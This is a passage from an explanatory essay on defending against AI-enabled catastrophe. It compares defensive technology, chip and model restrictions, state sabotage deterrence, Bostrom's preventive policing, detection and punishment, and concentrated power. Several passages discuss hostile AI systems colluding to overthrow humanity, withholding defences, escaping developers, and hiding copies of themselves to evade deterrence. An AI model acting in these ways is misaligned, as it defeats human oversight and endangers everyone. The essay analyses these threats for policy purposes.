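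Using AI systems from several companies would help only if they didn't collude. Lukas Finnveden thinks hostile systems might agree to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson answers that any one of them could betray the others to humans for a reward, and that people can use courts and contracts to make the promise of a reward credible. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replies that people couldn't verify or enforce a bargain with something much cleverer than they are. Davidson's idea therefore looks most useful for systems around human level, because people can still check much of what an informer at that level tells them.

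People can also limit how much they have to trust the designer. A technician can measure how many particles an air filter removes, whoever designed it, and a proof checker can reject a false proof from a hostile AI. Neither check can reveal a defence the AI chose not to invent. This is a good reason to fund defences people already understand before AI does most of the research.

### Spreading some technologies and restricting others

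Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept some of Buterin's approach but would not rely on defence alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose that societies widely share technologies that favour defence and restrict those that favour offence and could cause a catastrophe. An AI that finds flaws in web browsers might qualify for wide release because browsers receive frequent updates, but one that can design a pathogen would not.

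To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of leading models, and having AI companies screen requests as DNA suppliers screen orders. It also proposes that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, to deter any state from racing for dominance. Sabotage could range from disrupting a training run to bombing a data centre, and would let a state stop a project that might give a rival world dominance or escape control. The paper calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

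*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a single national project to build superintelligence, arguing that rivals would see the site by satellite and might attack it. But its own plan, which relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's bids for dominance, has a similar danger. A government could mistake an ordinary data centre for such a bid and sabotage it, which could start a war. To reduce the harm, the paper proposes placing data centres far from cities and making it clear in advance how each side would respond.

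Restrictions also keep useful tools from defenders, including scientists who need a virology model to develop vaccines. They also weaken over time as training costs fall. If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train and the price falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $1.4 million after six years, and far more groups will be able to afford one. Restrictions can delay misuse, but somebody has to build defences in the meantime or keep tightening the controls.

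### Bostrom's case for policing and global governance

Bostrom considers what a society could do if it couldn't defend itself against a technology or keep it from spreading. Censorship fails if others rediscover the idea, controlling materials fails if they are already widely available, and punishment fails against people who don't mind dying. This leaves what he calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. To show how intensive this policing might be, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officials to suspicious behaviour.

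If a tag cost $140 a year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Imperfect policing may be a bigger problem than the money. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. If policing stopped 99.9 per cent of 8,000 people, eight would still get through. Civilisation might survive if each of them could destroy one city, but not if each could kill everyone.

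Policing wouldn't restrain governments, so Bostrom also considers global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on vital matters. He doesn't claim that the benefits of either remedy outweigh its potential downsides, and he says almost nothing about those downsides because he considers them well known. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises his remedies, one reader defends him on this point by quoting him as saying that the case for these measures is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable.

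Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than stop every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"), partly because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system built to find them. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where it is available, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

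### Raising the attacker's risk

Another approach, which needs no world government, is to make it likely that attackers will be caught and punished. The security specialist David Bianco coined the term "attacker's dilemma" for this position, and Richard Bejtlich described a similar "intruder's dilemma" in 2009. Suppose an attacker gains G by succeeding, loses L if detected and punished, and has a chance d of being detected. The attack is profitable on average if (1 − d) × G is greater than d × L. If the gain is worth $10 million and the punishment costs $90 million, the attack stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds 10 per cent.

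Large attacks are often easier to detect because they involve more people. If fifty accomplices each have an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing the plot, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. AI could weaken this protection by doing the accomplices' work. If the attacker needs only two accomplices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, unless the AI reports the plot.

The approach also requires defenders to identify the attacker. A pathogen carries no reliable sign of who released it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace. A state that retaliated against the wrong country could start the war it was trying to prevent. More monitoring would reduce such mistakes, but it would also reduce privacy. Inspecting data centres is much less intrusive than recording everyone's conversations, however.

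Deterrence may work even less well on a rogue AI than on people who want to die, because the AI might hide copies of itself or build equipment where nobody could monitor it. An AI that needed particular data centres would have more to lose, so deterrence would work best before it could replace them.

### Which attackers each approach can stop

| Approach | Against people using AI | Against a rogue AI |
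|---|---|---|
| Clean air, vaccines and food stores | Helps | Helps, if the AI hasn't sabotaged them |
| Liability | Makes companies and users more careful | Helps by making machines harder to seize |
| Hardware pause | Does little about models that need few chips | Helps, if it comes before the AI has its own chips |
| Restrictions on chips and models | Helps, for as long as they last | Helps prevent an unsafe release, but not an escape from the developer |
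| Threats of sabotage between states | Restrains governments, but not terrorists | Helps prevent reckless training, but not an attack by an AI that has escaped |
| Preventive policing | Helps | Does little, except against human helpers |
| Global governance | Helps restrain states | Helps, if states agree to limit dangerous AI |
| Detection and punishment | Deters those who fear the consequences | Helps only if the AI has something to lose |

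Preventive policing is the defence that comes closest to being useful only against people. It is also one of the defences that concentrate power the most, so it is a poor choice for someone who mainly fears a rogue AI.

### Whether concentrated power is a price worth paying

Some people think an offence-dominant world leaves no alternative to concentrated power. They argue that mutual deterrence can work between two or three states but fails when thousands of groups can afford a weapon that nobody can stop. In their view, only an authority with better AI than everyone else could keep such weapons from spreading. In one version of the argument, the American and Chinese governments would take over the leading AI companies and jointly prevent others from building superintelligence.

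Supporters of this version add that ordinary people might still live well. Advanced AI could make supporting everyone so cheap that only a few of the rulers would need to care. Those few could also protect themselves by threatening the other rulers with the same unstoppable weapons. But selfish rulers could make the same threats, and people whose labour and votes no longer mattered would have no way to remove them. The argument also assumes that the rulers can control their own AI.

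Buterin thinks that a single dominant AI project would increase the danger, because nobody else could resist its AI if it turned out to be hostile. He also worries that the project would become closely tied to the military, which would make it harder to keep the AI safe. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with Buterin about much else, also rejects the idea that building one dominant AI is the only way forward. He would prefer international regulation of the most advanced AI, with power shared roughly as in the UN Security Council. A commenter replied that the Council's five permanent members can each veto its decisions, including any that would limit their own AI.

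The dispute depends partly on how bad people think permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction. Nobody has good estimates of the risks, but suppose that widely distributed AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that a monopoly would cut this to 4 per cent but add a 15 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. The monopoly would be the better choice only if tyranny were less than 40 per cent as bad as extinction. If the monopoly's own AI were likely to go rogue, the monopoly might instead raise the risk of extinction, and it would then be the worse choice however bad tyranny is.

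The case for concentrated power is strongest for a weapon that is cheap, able to kill billions, and impossible to defend against. Even then, it justifies control of only that weapon and the means to make it, which is far less than a monopoly on AI. Mirror life may be an example, and the scientists who study it have called for nobody to create it. The case is much weaker where air filters, vaccines or secure controllers can protect people. Governments can start paying for these defences before the dispute over concentrated power is settled.
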